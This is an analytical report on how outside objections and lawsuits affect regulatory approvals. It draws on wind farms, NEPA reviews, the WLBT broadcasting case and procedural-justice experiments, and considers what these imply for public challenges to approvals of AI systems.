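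Political decisions ended Cape Wind. A state panel refused to extend a permit for its transmission line, and a 2016 Massachusetts law on offshore wind barred the project from bidding for new contracts. The developer, Jim Gordon, gave up in December 2017 after investing more than $100 million of his own money.

Delay was dangerous for Cape Wind because its income depended on meeting a fixed date. An AI company that could not deliver to its one large customer until a case ended would face a similar risk.

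### North Sky River

North Sky River, a wind farm in Kern County, California, opened on schedule while a lawsuit against it was pending. Its developers leased private land from 29 owners and needed federal approval only for a 10-mile strip of public land linking the turbines to the grid. The Sierra Club, the Center for Biological Diversity and Defenders of Wildlife sued in April 2012, arguing that the federal study should have covered the whole project and its danger to birds. The wind farm was fully operating by December 2012. The trial court ruled against the groups a month later, and they lost their appeal in May 2015.

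These dates come from the Breakthrough Institute's *NEPA Nightmares II*, which presents the case as an example of obstruction. The institute infers that the groups wanted to delay construction until the project ran out of money. The trial judge was also sceptical, and thought a longer federal study would only let the groups repeat arguments they had already made to the county. But the lawsuit lasted three years without delaying the opening, so it is weak evidence that such lawsuits delay projects. It presumably brought the developer legal costs and worried some lenders, though the institute doesn't quantify either effect.

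Most challenges to AI approvals would probably look more like North Sky River than Cape Wind, provided judges grant few stays.

### Unions and business rivals in California

Californians can also challenge state and local approvals under the California Environmental Quality Act. Developers have long complained that unions and competitors use the law as a bargaining tool. A union might object to a power plant's emissions, then drop the complaint when the developer agrees to hire its members.

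A labour organisation challenged the air emission limits in the permit for Casa Diablo IV, a geothermal plant, and won on appeal. The court required the local air pollution authority to revoke its certification and do more analysis. Fraas and colleagues put the resulting delay at about seven years, one of the longest in their study. It is unclear whether the union cared more about the air or about jobs, but the appeal judges found the authority's environmental study inadequate.

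The state's courts have been willing to hear businesses too, although in 2000 a California appeal court refused to let a landfill company use the environmental law against a county's treatment of a rival. In *Save the Plastic Bag Coalition v. City of Manhattan Beach* (2011), the California Supreme Court rejected a stricter standing test for companies. It allowed plastic bag makers and distributors to contest a city's ban on plastic bags, then ruled against them because the ban was too minor to need a full study. The companies had an obvious commercial interest, but the court could decide the case without ruling on it.

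There is no good count of how many such suits are really about jobs or market share, because a plaintiff can sue through a newly formed association with an environmental name and many settlements are private. A taxi company could similarly back a residents' group that objects to driverless cars on safety grounds.

### Telling obstruction from sincere objection

The most useful sign of deliberate obstruction is probably that the challenger cannot name a change to the project that would satisfy them. At Panoche Valley, a Californian solar farm, three conservation groups gave up their right to appeal in return for a smaller project, which suggests they cared about the wildlife on the site. Koch does not seem to have wanted a better version of Cape Wind. Other warning signs are demands unrelated to the complaint, such as money or a hiring agreement, and objections held back until the project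 is about to start.

All of these signs can mislead. Someone who believes a frontier model could help kill millions of people may sincerely want no release at all. Objections can also come late for innocent reasons. Claimants told Banner that important evidence often appeared towards the end of the official examination or even after it.

Even knowing claimants' motives for certain would not help a court much. Banner declined to define an "inappropriate" challenge because an unsuccessful claim delays a project by the same amount whatever the claimant wanted. Many promoters told him that some claimants were trying to stop projects by making them more expensive, which the claimants' representatives denied. He did agree that claimants often presented disagreements about policy as legal errors.

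Cape Wind offers a stronger reason not to dismiss cases because of a backer's motives. The Alliance, whose best-known backer, Koch, openly wanted delay, was among the plaintiffs who proved that the government had not surveyed the seabed properly. Dismissing the case because of Koch's interview would have let construction go ahead without a proper check of whether the seabed could hold the turbines. It would also have punished the town and the tribe for an ally's motives, and future opponents would simply have learned to keep such motives private.

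Screening for legal merit works better, but it still lets through many claims that later fail. Of the 27 British claims on which judges had made some decision about permission, 19 got permission to proceed on at least one ground, yet very few succeeded in the end. An AI regulator that wants to limit the damage from bad challenges would do better to have them decided quickly than to rely on screening.

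### Who objects

Sincere objectors may still be unrepresentative. For their book *Neighborhood Defenders*, the political scientists Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer studied the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston. They matched people who spoke about new housing to voter records and found that the speakers were more likely than other voters to be older, male, long-time residents and homeowners. Only about 15 percent spoke in favour of it, a much lower share than support among the general public would predict.

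The pattern arises partly because the costs of a building fall on its neighbours, while many of those who would benefit have not yet moved in and may not know about the meeting. Driverless taxis create a similar imbalance, because residents know whom to blame for a blocked street, while pedestrians never find out that a safer car avoided hitting them. Companies can correct for this by recruiting supporters, and Waymo's application in California attracted far more messages of support than protests.

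With AI that judges people, the bias may run the other way. Rejected job applicants often do not know that software assessed them, and they are scattered across the country. A regulator that waits for objections may hear a lot from residents and competitors and almost nothing from applicants. Unrepresentative objectors can still be right about a defect, so the evidence from Boston is a stronger reason not to treat the number of objections as a vote than to ignore their content.

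### Objections written by AI

People can now get help objecting to planning applications for very little money. In November 2025 the *Guardian* reported on Objector, a British service that charged £45 to analyse an application, rank the possible grounds for objection by likely impact and draft a letter. It could also write a speech for the planning committee. Its founders, who had struggled to oppose a development near their home, presented it as a way to help people who could not afford an expert. Anyone can do much the same with a general-purpose chatbot.

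Claimants told Banner that the examination of large projects relied so heavily on written material that many members of the public could not take part. An AI model can help with this by reading thousands of pages in minutes and finding the passage about a particular street. For AI approvals, if the regulator published a developer's test results, a model could help a patients' group examine them without hiring a statistician.

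The extra work falls on the officials who must read the letters. If an officer takes ten minutes to read each one and check whether it raises a new point, 600 letters would take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, even if they all made the same argument. A planning lawyer told the *Guardian* that his firm had seen AI-written objections citing cases and appeal decisions that did not exist, which take longer to check than real ones. Evidence on the overall effect is still mostly anecdotal, and it is not clear whether AI-written letters have changed many decisions or mainly added to the reading.

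If AI makes objections easier to write, lawsuits may also increase, since US courts seldom hear points that nobody raised with the agency in time. A resident who once would have written a paragraph about noise can now submit twenty detailed grounds, and an agency that leaves one unanswered gives a future plaintiff a possible argument. Agencies are likely to respond with longer reports, perhaps also drafted by AI. Regulators could limit this by grouping identical points and answering each one once, with a person checking the grouping and the citations.

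## Whether outside challenges improve decisions

Answering objections takes up a lot of officials' time, and whether it is worthwhile depends partly on whether it improves their decisions. Most research on this covers hearings, advisory committees and negotiations held before a decision. Far fewer studies examine what lawsuits change afterwards, and nearly all the evidence comes from environmental agencies.

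### Scoring 239 decisions

The largest study is Beierle and Cayford's *Democracy in Practice*, a 2002 book from Resources for the Future. It drew on 239 published accounts of Americans taking part in environmental decisions since 1970, such as where to put a factory, how to manage a park or how to clean up a weapons plant. The team screened more than 1,800 accounts to find these 239, then scored each of the 239 on over 100 items, usually as low, medium or high. Two readers separately scored about a tenth of the cases, and the team treated agreement on two thirds of the scores as good enough.

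Beierle and Cayford (2001), in *Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation*, report that decision quality was high in 68 percent of the 172 cases with enough information to score. But the scoring was generous. Beierle (2000), in *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions*, lists the eight questions behind the score, and few cases had answers to more than two of them.

| Question | Cases with an answer | High or yes |
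|---|---|---|
| Was the decision more cost-effective than the likely alternative? | 18 | 9 |
| Did some participants gain without others losing? | 70 | 48 |
| Did participants or the account's author think it better? | 44 | 29 |
| Did some other measure suggest it was better? | 21 | 13 |
| Did participants add information? | 58 | 49 |
| Did they contribute technical analysis? | 70 | 44 |
| Did they come up with new ideas? | 35 | 29 |
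| Did they bring a broader view of the problem? | 29 | 25 |

The first four questions compare the decision with what the agency would probably have done otherwise, which was often vague. On the last four, a case earned credit for contributing something, because Beierle assumed that some public input was better than none. A case could therefore score high because residents supplied new information, even if the agency did not use it. Cost-effectiveness is the most demanding test, and half of the 18 cases passed it. Authors may also prefer to write up successes. Beierle and Cayford found some such bias but judged it too small to change their conclusions.

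The form of participation made a large difference. Decision quality was high in 38 of 47 negotiations and mediations, but in only about half of the cases that relied on public meetings. At the Lipari landfill in New Jersey, the Environmental Protection Agency held public meetings in the early 1980s with a tightly controlled agenda. Residents had little technical help and contributed little. At Fernald, a former nuclear weapons plant in Ohio, the Department of Energy set up a citizens' committee in the 1990s that worked for two years, hired consultants and had to reach consensus. The department credited the committee's cleanup plan with saving taxpayers more than $2 billion.

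Some of this gap is probably due to money and commitment, since negotiations tend to be longer and better funded. Cases where participants had good technical resources were only slightly more likely to produce good outcomes (a correlation of 0.22), partly because some agencies gave well-informed people no real influence.

Negotiation can also look successful because difficult groups or issues were left out. In 36 percent of the 73 negotiated cases that resolved a conflict, leaving out a group or an issue made agreement possible or at least easier. In the early 1990s the Environmental Protection Agency negotiated rules on cleaner petrol with industry and environmental groups. The participants probably got a cheaper and more satisfactory rule than they otherwise would have. But nobody had consulted the drivers who would pay for it, and drivers at a hearing in Milwaukee were furious. An AI regulator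 could make the same mistake by negotiating only with developers and a few established advocacy groups.

Beierle and Cayford's results support involving outsiders early more directly than letting them sue, because the two did not study citizen suits, in which a statute lets private people enforce a public law against a violator or a regulator. But an agency may negotiate more seriously with people who can take it to court.

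### The National Research Council's review

In 2008 the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed this study and many others. *The Effects of Public Participation*, a chapter of that review, reports that more participation is associated, on average, with better decisions, greater acceptance, and a better ability to handle later problems. But participation sometimes produces worse results than a less open process would have.

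One study in the review compared eight Environmental Protection Agency rules that the agency negotiated with interested parties with six that it wrote conventionally. Laura Langbein questioned 152 participants, who rated the negotiated rules higher on 13 of 15 measures, including the quality of the scientific analysis. Lawsuits over the two groups of rules were equally frequent.

People who have spent months negotiating a rule may rate its science highly because they liked the process. The reviewers warned about such "halo effects", and a study of estuaries suggests they matter. Participants in 20 estuaries in a federal joint-planning programme rated their policies as more effective than participants in 10 other estuaries did, but they cooperated less in practice. They may have cooperated less because the programme attracted harder cases.

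In Beierle and Cayford's data, cases with good decisions also tended to do well on trust, conflict resolution and public education. The reviewers took this as evidence that agencies need not sacrifice quality to win acceptance. That is plausible, but halo effects could also explain part of the result. The scores for a case all came from the same published account, and an author who admired a process may have praised every part of it.

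The review found that no format works best everywhere. Beierle and Cayford put most weight on the participants' motivation and the agency's responsiveness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking* quotes the review as saying that agencies need a "commitment to use the process to inform their actions" and warning that the power to define the questions is critical. By that standard the Waymo proceeding was poor, because the commission's staff had ruled out San Francisco's protest.

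### From draft to final decision

Comparing an agency's draft with its final decision relies less on participants' opinions. In *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment*, Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues (2025) examined 108 environmental impact statements spanning 22 years. Agencies changed the alternatives they were considering in 78 of them and credited public comments in 69 of those. They also changed their plans for reducing damage in 45 cases and switched to a new preferred option in 21 of 104, crediting comments every time. The paper reports that comments substantively altered 62 percent of decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the 69 cases of changed alternatives, which alone make up 64 percent, so the percentages are best treated as approximate.

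The agencies decided which changes to credit to comments. They have to respond to comments, and an agency that expects a lawsuit has good reason to show that it listened. Some changes would probably have happened anyway as engineers refined the design.

Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa (2019), in *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?*, found that public comments had almost no effect on the balance of topics in environmental impact statements. They trained a neural network to sort sentences by topic, such as habitat or air quality, in the statements for 27 water and energy projects in California. Commenters stressed different topics from the drafts, and the researchers expected the final versions to give those topics more space, but the balance barely changed.

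Both findings may be right, because an agency could reverse its conclusion about an endangered species without writing any more sentences about it. Ulibarri and colleagues acknowledge that they would have missed such a change, though they noticed no major reversals in the statements they read themselves. They also left out the section in which agencies reply to comments, and they could not see what people had achieved before the draft appeared. Stava and colleagues looked more directly at the decision, but some of the changes they counted may have been minor.

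Two other studies come closer to measuring environmental damage. Ruple and Capone (2016), in *NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate*, followed oil and gas projects in the western United States. The projects' expected impacts fell mainly between the draft and final statements, which is when the public comments, and fell further where the agency had considered more alternatives. Ruple and Capone attributed some of the reduction, but not all of it, to other laws and changes in technology. *NEPA, FLPMA, and Impact Reduction*, their study of 16 federal land plans, found that revised plans put stricter conditions on drilling without a statistically significant change in jobs or the pace of development, though so small a sample could easily have missed a modest effect on jobs.

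*When Will They Listen?*, a study published by the Mercatus Center, found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised about regulations with large economic effects. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, and substantive objections significantly less often. Agencies answered comments on a rule's legal basis in the most detail but rarely changed the policy. Prasad reports in *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?* that about 1,000 campaigns on 21 environmental rules brought no substantive changes, although the agency responded to most comments. Thousands of similar AI-written letters against an approval would therefore probably achieve less than one letter containing a fact the regulator did not know.

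### After a court sends a decision back

Courts that find an environmental study inadequate usually order a better one, and the agency may then approve the same project again. Critics call the National Environmental Policy Act a "mere paperwork statute", according to *Pluralism and the Environment Revisited*, a law review article.

The Dakota Access oil pipeline fits that criticism. In June 2017, two weeks after oil began flowing commercially, a federal judge ruled that the US Army Corps of Engineers had not properly considered how a spill would affect the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe's fishing and hunting rights. He sent the decision back to the Corps but left the pipeline running. Fourteen months later the Corps confirmed its original conclusion. In 2020 the judge found the new analysis inadequate too, ordered a full impact statement, and cancelled the permission to cross federal land. An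 appeals court upheld those two orders in 2021 but not his order to shut the pipeline down, so the pipeline kept carrying oil without a valid permit for the crossing.

Legal Planet's *Can NEPA Change Agency Decisionmaking?* (2025) raises a more general problem. Congress passed NEPA partly because it believed agencies were unsympathetic to the environment, and an agency that does not care about environmental damage has little reason to change its plans after learning more about that damage. Such an agency may still respond to the cost of another study or the embarrassment of losing in court.

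No one seems to have counted how often environmental projects change after a court sends an approval back to the agency, but two studies cover government decisions more generally. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott found in 1990 that when US appeals courts sent decisions back to federal agencies, challengers eventually won major changes in about 40 percent of cases. In Australia, Robin Creyke and John McMillan found in 2004 that about 60 percent of people who won judicial review later got a favourable decision from the agency.

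The sceptics are right that agencies often make the same decision twice, but a substantial share do not. These figures may be too optimistic for large projects, because an official can revise one person's file much more easily than reroute a pipeline. But approving the same project again isn't always a failure, because the first decision may have been right or the second may have added useful conditions.

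AI systems are cheaper to alter than pipelines, so a remand that exposed a fault might lead to a repair more often than it does in pipeline cases. But if the court only asked for a fuller explanation, the regulator could produce one within weeks, probably with AI's help, and the system would stay the same.

### Citizen suits and official enforcement

Outsiders can also improve results by enforcing the conditions of an approval. The US Clean Water Act, for example, lets citizens sue a plant that discharges more pollution than its permit allows. Such suits could lead officials to enforce less themselves and leave the work to private groups. Most research treats public and private enforcement as substitutes, according to *Redundant Public-Private Enforcement*, a law article that defends having both.

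In 2010, Christian Langpap and Jay Shimshack used data on facilities that discharge wastewater under the Clean Water Act to test whether citizen suits led officials to do more or less of their own monitoring and punishing. The suits reduced official monitoring but increased official penalties. Officials may have monitored less because they relied on private groups to watch the plants, and penalized more because the suits supplied evidence or made inaction embarrassing. Less monitoring weakens deterrence and more penalties strengthen it, so the suits could have raised or lowered pollution overall.

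Plants must measure their own discharges and file regular public reports, so a group can often prove a violation from the company's own figures. People contesting an AI approval would need an equivalent, such as published test results and incident reports. Without it, AI systems could receive less scrutiny overall if a regulator cut back its monitoring in the hope that outsiders would make up the difference.

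### The television viewers of Jackson, Mississippi

*United Church of Christ v. FCC* is probably the best-known American case in which members of the public contested an approval with their own evidence. The approval was a broadcasting licence, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to renew every few years. The licence belonged to WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, whose service area was about 45 percent Black. According to a 1955 complaint, WLBT had cut off a network programme on race relations while a lawyer for the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, was speaking, and shown a sign reading "Sorry, Cable Trouble". Viewers also complained that the station promoted segregation and refused airtime to opponents.

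In 1964 the United Church of Christ and two Black civil rights leaders from Mississippi, Aaron Henry and Robert Smith, asked the FCC not to renew the licence of WLBT, a television station in Jackson. Volunteers had monitored a week of the station's broadcasts and recorded how it treated Black people and racial issues. The FCC replied that the petitioners lacked standing because their interest was no different from that of the general public. Until then it had granted standing mainly to competitors and to stations worried about interference with their signal. The FCC acknowledged serious questions about WLBT but renewed its licence for a year without a hearing.

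The D.C. Circuit overturned this in 1966. Judge Warren Burger, a conservative who later became Chief Justice, wrote that experience no longer supported the assumption that the FCC could always represent viewers by itself. He ordered a hearing in which representatives of the public could intervene, but let the FCC limit how many took part.

At first, the viewers' right to take part did not change the result. The FCC's hearing examiner required the church to prove its case instead of requiring the station to show that it deserved renewal, and gave the monitoring study little weight. In 1968 the FCC renewed the licence for three years. The viewers appealed again, and in 1969 Burger's court criticised the FCC's "curious neutrality-in-favor-of-the-licensee", cancelled the renewal and told the FCC to invite new applicants. In 1971 a non-profit group with Black and white directors took over the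 station for an interim period and appointed a Black general manager.

The case took seven years from the petition to the change of operator, and WLBT kept broadcasting throughout. Gaining standing got the viewers a hearing, but the regulator reached the same decision. The outcome changed only after the court corrected the burden of proof and cancelled the approval. The case shows that outsiders can expose a regulator's mistake, but not how often they do, since it is a single case and is famous because the challengers won.

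### What outsiders could add to an AI approval

The viewers succeeded because they had watched the programmes, which the FCC's staff in Washington could not easily do. The 2008 review describes a similar gap in assessing toxic chemicals. Some people face much higher exposure because of their jobs, diet or customs, but risk assessors often missed this because they did not ask them (National Academies, citing a presidential commission).

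The same thing could happen with AI testing. Suppose a hospital tool misses 5 percent of serious cases among most patients but 25 percent among patients from one small community, perhaps because few of them appeared in its training data. If that community makes up 2 percent of the test sample, the regulator sees an overall miss rate of 5.4 percent. At a hospital where it makes up 40 percent of patients, the rate is 13 percent. A patients' group there could give the regulator information that is missing from the average.

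Outsiders also see incidents that the developer may not record. A bus driver knows how long a stopped robotaxi blocked the road, and a firefighter knows whether it was in the way at a fire. Residents know that a street floods or that a school lets out at three. None of this requires access to the software, and a regulator could check most of it quickly.

Outsiders rarely know how the product works inside. The Houston teachers, for example, could not check how the vendor had calculated their scores. With a frontier model, outsiders do not see the training data, the internal tests or the versions the developer decided not to release. They can question a chatbot and record its answers, much as the volunteers recorded WLBT, but only after it becomes public. Even then, a rare and dangerous ability, such as helping with an attack, may never appear in ordinary use. Outsiders therefore have the least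 to contribute where the feared harm is largest, unless the regulator shows them the test results or lets independent experts run tests before the release.

Outsiders have more to offer when a regulator decides whether a system should stay in use than when it first approves one. When the television station WLBT's licence came up for renewal, challengers could point to years of its broadcasts. If AI approvals expired after a year or two, patients, drivers and residents could use each renewal to present what they had seen, without having to persuade the regulator to reopen a settled decision.

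### Why so little research measures outcomes

Environmental agencies build only one version of a project, so nobody can observe what would have happened without the objections. Opponents also choose which projects to fight, which makes contested and uncontested projects hard to compare. Beierle thought researchers could find matched sets of decisions, with and without participation, for at most a handful of cases, and would still disagree about what "quality" means. The 2008 review found very limited evidence on anything beyond the immediate result.

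Digital records will help with part of this. Munikoti, Nally and colleagues (2025), in *NEPATEC v2.0*, released about 120,000 NEPA documents from 60,000 projects, whereas Ulibarri and colleagues could study 27 projects. Researchers could use the documents for the kind of test that Judge-Lord proposes in *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, which looks for concerns that activists raise after a draft omits them and that then appear in the final version. But the documents record what agencies predicted and decided, not what happened to the river. According to the Northern Alaska Environmental Center's *AI Is Entering Federal Permitting*, PermitAI, a federal tool that searches and summarises such documents, also does not track whether a court found them inadequate. An official who relied on it could copy a passage that a judge had already rejected.

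An AI regulator could measure outcomes more easily, because the same software runs in many places and can log its own errors. It could also randomly choose half of the applications, pay an outside group to examine those systems and submit objections, and compare serious incidents in the two halves over the next two years. If 10 percent of ordinary approvals led to a serious incident and outside review cut this to 5 percent, the regulator would need about 430 applications in each half to have a good chance of detecting the difference. This is feasible for medical software, since the FDA has authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, but developers release far too few frontier models. For those, the regulator could record each objection, any changes made in response and whether the predicted harm occurred.

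## Experiments and surveys on participation and legitimacy

Even when outside challenges don't change a decision, they might make people more willing to accept it. Supporters of participation often call this legitimacy, but the word has two meanings. In political philosophy, a legitimate authority has a right to decide, whatever people think of it. In sociology, an authority is legitimate if the people under it believe it uses its power rightfully. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses the sociological meaning and argues that good performance does not guarantee legitimacy. Social media gave far more people a way to publish, yet the public came to question why a handful of companies should set the rules for speech.

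Experiments can measure only what people believe, typically by asking how fair a decision was and how willing they are to accept it. A regulator could score well on both questions by holding friendly hearings before approving a dangerous system. The psychologist Robert MacCoun warned that people care so much about fair procedure that others can exploit this concern, so higher acceptance is not a benefit if the approval was wrong.

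### Being heard

Psychologists who study procedural justice claim that people accept losing more readily if the process was fair, and especially if they had a chance to put their case, which the researchers call "voice". John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued in 1975 that people want voice because it gives them some control over the result. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler later added that people also take it as a sign that the authority respects them. If control were the only reason, people would not value voice once the decision was final.

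In a 1990 laboratory experiment by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, an experimenter set students a target for a task. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter chose the target, some only after it was final, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change anything still rated it fairer than those who never spoke. This suggests that influence over the decision explains only part of why having a say makes a procedure seem fair. The students had far less at stake than someone who could lose a job to an approved AI system.

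*Action or opportunity* reports another laboratory experiment, with 100 undergraduates. Having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair the students thought the procedure was, but actually speaking did not. If this holds outside the laboratory, people who never object to an AI approval may still value being able to object.

### Getting the preferred outcome

Much of this research concerns decisions about one person. An AI approval is closer to a policy, because it affects many people at once, and procedure seems to matter less for policies. Political scientists in Sweden tested this in 27 experiments. Eighteen used written scenarios, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools. In the other nine, they gave school classes an average of about $290 to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party, and randomly varied how each class decided.

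Getting the preferred outcome consistently raised acceptance about twice as much as a better procedure did. That ratio overstates the effect a regulator could expect from better procedure, because many of the comparisons were between a direct vote of the people affected and a decision by officials, and a regulator can seldom offer a vote. It rarely made any difference whether experts or elected politicians decided. Most participants were teenagers, so the researchers repeated the test on 1,001 Swedish adults, using a proposed local ban on begging. The outcome again had a large effect, while the effect of holding a referendum was small and not statistically significant. In two general-population experiments in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, people who got their way also considered the decision much more acceptable.

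In 25 of the 27 Swedish experiments, people who got the outcome they wanted also rated the procedure as fairer. Suppose, for illustration, that a hearing raises people's rating of the process by one point on a seven-point scale, and that each extra point makes them half a point more willing to accept the decision. The hearing then raises acceptance by half a point. Suppose also that winning raises the rating by 0.8 points, which adds 0.4 points of acceptance, and adds another 0.6 directly, for a total of one point. People who rated the process three points apart would differ in acceptance by at least 1.5 points, so a researcher who merely compared them could easily credit hearings with far more than the half point they add.

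These results concern single decisions, but a regulator makes many. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed earlier research in *An integrative framework* and reported that fair outcomes matter more than fair procedures for satisfaction with a decision, but fair procedures matter more for what people think of the institution that made it. The Swedish researchers also allow that good procedure may build trust in authorities over time, though their experiments did not measure this. An AI regulator might therefore gain little from a hearing on one robotaxi permit, but much from a reputation for fair hearings.

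### What officials do after the decision

Most experiments on voice concern what happens before a decision. De Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson (2023), in *Det är inte över förrän det är över* ("It's not over until it's over"), tested what officials can do afterwards. They described a fictional school closure in Sweden to two groups. The 2,911 people in one group read about it as residents of the municipality, half of them with a friend whose child went to the school. The 3,704 people in the other group imagined that their own child went there. They varied how officials announced and explained the closure, whether parents could influence how it was carried out, and whether officials had consulted parents beforehand.

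People who imagined being parents were harder to persuade, but the results were clearest among them. They were more accepting of a school closure if officials told them about it directly, explained the benefits, such as better teaching, and let them help decide how to carry it out. These steps helped whether or not officials had consulted parents first. The researchers caution that reading a fictional story about a closure differs from experiencing one.

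An AI regulator could do something similar at low cost. After approving driverless taxis, for example, it could let firefighters help write the rules for moving a stopped car out of the way. This would not satisfy people who oppose the cars altogether.

### Appeals against algorithmic decisions

In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), an early study of appeals against algorithmic decisions, Henrietta Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose between processes that differed in who did the review, how it worked and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. They also considered human review with participation the fairest, partly because they thought it gave them the best chance of a favourable result. Similarly, people find hearings fairer when they expect them to go their way.

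In one survey experiment on companies' algorithmic decisions, an appeal process could make the decisions seem more legitimate, but notices and impact statements generally did not. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes an experiment in which being able to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, but there was no evidence that human oversight did.

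In the most informative recent experiment, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), 1,919 American job seekers saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and chose the system in each pair they would rather be evaluated by. The systems' features varied at random, including the share of qualified applicants each wrongly rejected. The table shows how much each change raised the chance that job seekers chose a system, averaged over its other features.

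| Change to the hiring system | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| Rejected applicants can get a human review | +15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | +12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
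| An independent auditor checks for bias | +6.8 |

Wang and colleagues also tested why people want an appeal. Out of 1,000 qualified applicants, a system with a 10 percent error rate wrongly rejects 100, and one with a 30 percent error rate wrongly rejects 300. If appeals reversed half of these rejections, they would help 50 people in the first case and 150 in the second. Applicants who cared only about correcting mistakes should have valued an appeal much more at the higher error rate, but the value of an appeal changed by less than three percentage points across that range.

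This fits the idea that people value an appeal partly as a mark of respect, but there are other explanations. Applicants may have doubted that an appeal would work in a system that made so many mistakes, or taken the offer of one as a sign that the system was more accurate than its stated error rate implied. The appeals in the experiment also took no time or effort, unlike real ones. Nobody had been rejected, so the results show which system people would choose in advance, not how they would feel after losing.

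The same survey shows why a regulator should not treat people's use of an AI system as consent to it. Respondents were more inclined to apply to employers that use AI in hiring (3.24 on a five-point scale) than to regard AI hiring as legitimate (2.85). About 8 percent doubted its legitimacy but intended to apply anyway, presumably because they needed a job.

### Neighbours of wind farms

Unlike most of these experiments, surveys can study people living with a real decision. Jeremy Firestone and colleagues, in *Reconsidering Barriers to Wind Power Projects* (2018), analysed a national survey of 1,705 Americans living within about five miles of a wind turbine, focusing on those who knew about the project before construction. Neighbours were more likely to call the planning process fair if they thought the developer had been open, the community could influence the result, and residents had a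 say. Of these, the developer's openness had the strongest association with perceived fairness. Perceived openness and influence were also associated with a more favourable view of the wind farm, even after the researchers accounted for its looks, noise and effect on the landscape.

These associations may run in the opposite direction. Someone who likes the turbines may remember the developer as open, just as the Swedish participants who got their way rated the procedure as fairer. An open developer may also be more considerate in general, choosing better sites or paying neighbours more. The survey took place after the turbines were up, so people may have been recalling meetings from years earlier, and some of the unhappiest neighbours may have moved away.

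Panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly, can help establish which opinion came first. One published in 2006, about a large land-use dispute, found that people's views on whether the process was fair affected their trust in the authority and their willingness to accept the outcome. But an unmeasured factor could still have influenced all three. A regulator with ten similar cities awaiting robotaxi permits could learn more by randomly choosing five for extra consultation and surveying residents of all ten a year later, though with so few cities only a large effect would be detectable.

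### When taking part changes nothing

Critics of participation argue that asking people for their views and then ignoring them breeds cynicism. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) noted in *Scaling Up?* that research on citizens' panels, which advise governments on policy, had neglected the possible damage when governments do not follow the advice. In a Belgian survey experiment with about 3,100 people, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere found that, compared with an ordinary decision by politicians, a panel raised political support if the government adopted its recommendations but lowered it if the government did not.

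*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) describes how agencies can take in objections without acting on them. It examines official documents from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses a tool to screen reports of child neglect; from Detroit's police camera network; and from Oakland's scheme for community control of police surveillance. It argues that agencies turn residents' input into meeting counts, coded feedback and compliance reports, until that input no longer threatens the agency's authority. Oakland partly escaped this, but the article does not count this exception against its argument, which makes the argument hard to disprove. Because the article analyses documents, it also cannot show whether residents became more cynical.

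One reply is that consulting people causes problems only when they are then ignored. In a survey experiment and a case study, Esaiasson and his co-authors found that people rewarded politicians who listened and explained themselves more than those who simply followed majority opinion. But this worked only if people believed that the politicians had really paid attention, and those on the losing side found this hard to believe. The 1990 laboratory result, in which people thought it fairer to speak too late to affect the decision than not to speak at all, may therefore not carry over to a bitter public dispute.

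A right to sue may do more for legitimacy than a hearing because a judge can force the regulator to reconsider. There is also some evidence that people defer to courts. *Why do people accept public policies they oppose?* reports an experiment on a representative sample of Americans in which the Supreme Court was better than Congress at using its legitimacy to gain acceptance for an unwelcome policy. But the experiment is about two decades old, and public approval of the Court has fallen since. It also concerned the country's highest court. If a local judge dismissed a case for lack of standing, without considering whether the AI system was safe, the challengers might well be angrier than before.

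### Whether others feel represented

Another objection is that the people who speak up are not typical of those affected, as with the older homeowners who dominate planning meetings around Boston. Being atypical matters more for acceptance than for finding errors. An unusual objector can spot a real fault in an AI system, but a hearing for a campaign group that a rejected job applicant has never heard of may not make her feel any better. In the Swedish school experiments, the evidence was clearest among people who imagined themselves as parents, so officials may gain less acceptance from everyone else.

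Many citizens' panels choose participants at random, which makes the panels more representative, but an advisory panel has no power to challenge an approval. People could also hear from a wider range of those affected. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) built a tool in which an AI interviewer talks to people for about 45 minutes about their lives and their views on policies such as a higher minimum wage. Other participants can then see each person's likely position and listen to recordings of their experiences.

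A randomised experiment presented 181 online participants with decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used this display found the decisions more legitimate and trusted the process more, but they did not consistently become more curious about other people or more willing to talk to them. The sample was small and the policies were hypothetical. A regulator could use such a tool to present the experiences of job applicants or patients who would never come to a hearing, but it would make people more likely to accept bad approvals as well as good ones.

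### Challenging an approval that concerns someone else

Nearly all of this research studies people who take part in a decision or appeal against one about themselves. Wang and colleagues, for example, asked applicants only about systems that would judge them. Hardly any experiment tests the right to sue over an approval given to someone else. Part of the reason may be how people think about contesting AI. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government about its AI ethics principles, and found disagreement about what contesting a decision involves but agreement that its purpose was to protect individuals.

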